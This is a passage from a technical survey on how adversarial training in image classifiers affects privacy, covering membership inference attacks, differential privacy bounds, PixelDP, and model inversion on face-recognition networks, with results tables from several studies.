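$$\max_t \big[\mathrm{RA}_{\text{train}}(t) - \mathrm{RA}_{\text{test}}(t)\big]$$

which is the largest vertical gap between the two robustness curves. The robust generalisation gap at any single budget is therefore a lower limit on the advantage of an attacker who knows the distances. For the PGD network in the table, the gap at 8/255 is 49.5 points, which corresponds to a membership accuracy of 74.7%. The confidence attack reached 75.7%.

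The invented model A shows the weakness of a single distance threshold. Suppose its training images all have a distance of 9/255, while its ten test inputs have the distances given earlier. An attacker who labels everything above 8/255 a member correctly labels every member but wrongly labels half of the non-members. The attack's average accuracy across the two groups is 75%, but it can't reliably show that any particular image was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can work at low false-positive rates.

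Exact distances to several wrong classes are more informative than the distance to one. Song and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 image towards all nine wrong labels and trained a small classifier on the network's responses. This beat their other attacks in all ten classes, with accuracies from 69% to 91%. They also found that dividing the logits by a constant, which makes the network less confident, made confidence attacks less successful. That defence cannot stop a label-only attack, because it doesn't change any labels or distances.

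Adversarial changes can also mislead an attacker who tests whether an image was in the training data. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) considers images altered so that this test wrongly reports them as training data. This matters when an auditor uses the test as evidence that a company trained on someone's pictures.

### From gradients to a privacy guarantee

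Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is private. Differential privacy is a guarantee that replacing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training only slightly:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S) \in B] \;\le\; e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S') \in B] + \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ are data sets that differ in one record, and $B$ is any set of possible models. The privacy parameters $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are usually written ε and δ, but those symbols already have other meanings in work on robustness. Smaller values mean more privacy. The definition also limits membership inference: the true-positive rate can be at most $e^\kappa$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\tau$. With $\kappa = 1$ and a negligible $\tau$, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members.

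He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, used this definition to build a theory of the conflict. They measure robustness by how much adversarial training enlarges the biggest gradient a single example can produce. At training step $t$, the ratio is

$$I_t = \frac{\max_{(x,y)} \big\|\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_t^{\text{adv}}, x+\delta, y)\big\|}{\max_{(x,y)} \big\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t^{\text{ord}}, x, y)\big\|}$$

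where the superscripts mark the parameters from adversarial and ordinary training. They combine the ratios from all the steps into one number, $I$, by averaging their fourth powers and taking the fourth root. In practice they estimate each maximum from a small batch of examples. In their experiments, $I$ rose with both the training budget and accuracy under attack.

The privacy guarantee follows in three steps:

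1. Replacing one of $N$ examples shifts the average gradient by at most $2GI_t/N$, where $G$ is the largest gradient norm in ordinary training.
2. Each training step uses a random batch, which makes the gradient noisy. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution of width $b$, the step is differentially private with parameter $2GI_t/(Nb)$.
3. A composition theorem adds up the privacy lost over $T$ steps.

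The result is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \frac{2GI}{Nb}\sqrt{2T\log(1/\tau)}$$

so doubling $I$ doubles $\kappa$ if everything else stays the same. He and colleagues then prove that a differentially private procedure cannot depend much on any one example, which limits overfitting. If the loss never exceeds $M$, the expected gap in loss between training and new data is at most

$$M(1-e^{-\kappa}) + M\tau e^{-\kappa}$$

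With $M = 1$ and a tiny $\tau$, this bound is about 0.095 for $\kappa = 0.1$ but 0.95 for $\kappa = 3$, which makes it almost uninformative. Keeping $\kappa$ small is difficult over a long training run. The experiments used 80,000 steps, and with $\tau = 1/50{,}000$ the square root is about 1,300.

The theory supports a conflict between robustness and privacy but doesn't prove one, because it gives only an upper limit on leakage, and a higher limit doesn't mean that more leaks. The comparison also assumes that the noise width $b$ is the same for both kinds of training. If adversarial training enlarged the noise as much as the gradients, the difference would disappear. The Laplace noise is also an idealisation. He and colleagues found that the noise in real training looked roughly Laplacian, but a finite data set has only finitely many possible batches, and replacing one example can change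 their gradients. The strict guarantee therefore doesn't apply to standard training, which adds no noise of its own.

Their experiments covered 48 settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 10/255 and $\ell_2$ budgets from 0 to 300/255. Membership accuracy rose with $I$, and so did the generalisation gap, the difference in ordinary accuracy between training and test images. But the attack again used one confidence threshold for all images. Such attacks succeed largely because of the generalisation gap, so the two trends are not independent evidence.

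### What per-example attacks change

Li and colleagues suspected that these single-threshold attacks had given misleading results. They define an image's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. An odd image that networks label correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time otherwise has a score of 0.8. Images with high scores are the most exposed, yet the usual attacks were least likely to recognise them as members, while LiRA was good at finding them.

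Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with LiRA. For each training method, they trained 128 networks on random halves of 60,000 images and attacked ten of the networks. The adversarial methods used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. AWP, adversarial weight perturbation, is a method for reducing robust overfitting. The true-positive rates are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training | CIFAR-10, average accuracy | CIFAR-10, true-positive rate | CIFAR-100, average accuracy | CIFAR-100, true-positive rate |
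|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 8.2% | 83.2% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 78.8% | 23.8% | 93.6% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 77.2% | 17.9% | 92.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD with AWP | 72.1% | 10.6% | 88.1% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 74.9% | 12.4% | 91.9% | 57.5% |

Plain adversarial training still leaks more when measured with the better attack. It nearly triples the share of CIFAR-10 members that an attacker can identify with few false alarms, and doubles the share on CIFAR-100. Memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 were also generally higher after adversarial training.

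But the size of the leak depends heavily on the training method. Adding AWP to PGD training removes most of the increase on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the remaining difference from ordinary training is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten attacked networks, which was 3.5 points. By average accuracy alone, the AWP network would still look much leakier than the ordinary one. The data matter at least as much as the defence, since an ordinary CIFAR-100 network exposes more of its members than any of the robust CIFAR-10 networks.

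Li and colleagues conclude that, among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness does not necessarily reduce privacy. This is compatible with the findings of Song and colleagues, who mainly compared robust networks with ordinary ones. Much of the apparent disagreement about membership inference therefore comes from which models researchers compare. The measured privacy loss also depends on the attack and the score, but standard robust training methods show some loss even under the strongest attack.

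### Combining robustness with differential privacy

A trainer can limit the leak directly by using differential privacy, which usually means shrinking any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. The same procedure works with attacked images, provided the attack on each image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The fixed size then replaces the largest gradient in the theory of He and colleagues, so the ratio $I$ no longer appears and the guarantee is the same for ordinary and adversarial training. According to He and colleagues, Phan and others have designed algorithms with guarantees for both privacy and robustness. Strong privacy and some robustness are therefore compatible in principle, although the noise and the smaller gradients usually reduce accuracy.

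PixelDP (Lecuyer et al., 2019), an early form of randomised smoothing, uses differential privacy to certify robustness rather than protect privacy. It treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Noise inside the network ensures that a small change to the image can raise or lower each class's average score by at most a factor of $e^\kappa$, ignoring $\tau$. The prediction therefore cannot change if the top score is more than $e^{2\kappa}$ times the runner-up's. With $\kappa = 0.5$, that factor is about 2.7, so average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would certify the prediction.

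PixelDP applies differential privacy to the pixels of the image being classified, which protects the prediction from changes to that image. It doesn't hide which images the network trained on, and Song and colleagues found that PixelDP increased the accuracy of membership inference.

### Reconstructing faces

Two studies from 2026 test another kind of privacy attack, model inversion, on face-recognition networks. The attacker uses an image generator to search for a face that the network assigns to a chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the result shows that person. The attack reveals what a person looks like, rather than whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

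A network can reveal which images it was trained on even when model inversion fails. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise. It labelled 99.6% of its training images "correctly" but only 0.1% of new ones. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels could identify members almost perfectly by checking whether the network's answers matched them, but model inversion failed.

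Torp and colleagues argue that inversion depends on robust features, the visible patterns that small changes do not disturb. Across 18 networks, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at three tiny budgets together accounted for about 95% of the variation in how often reconstruction succeeded. They had to use tiny budgets because every network had zero accuracy at about 8/255. As a more direct test, they trained networks to rely on fragile features instead, and the reconstruction success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%.

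Their formula fitted other defences much less well, and adversarially trained networks leaked far less than it predicted. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that the attack and the scoring were partly responsible. Changing the attack's loss and step size raised its success against one privacy defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. They also scored the same reconstructed faces with a second, adversarially trained classifier. The table shows the share of faces that each classifier recognised under the original attack.

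| Network | FaceScrub, standard judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, standard judge | CelebA, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarially trained, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training seems to protect privacy on both data sets when the reconstructed faces are scored with the standard judge, but seems to harm it when they are scored with the robust judge. The networks, the attack and the faces are identical, so the reversal comes entirely from the scoring. With the stronger attacks and the robust judge, Smith and colleagues could predict leakage from robustness much better, including for defences they had not used to fit the formula. They don't treat either judge as the truth, and a robust judge may favour faces from robust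 networks because the judge and the networks rely on similar features. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would test more directly what the attack exposes.
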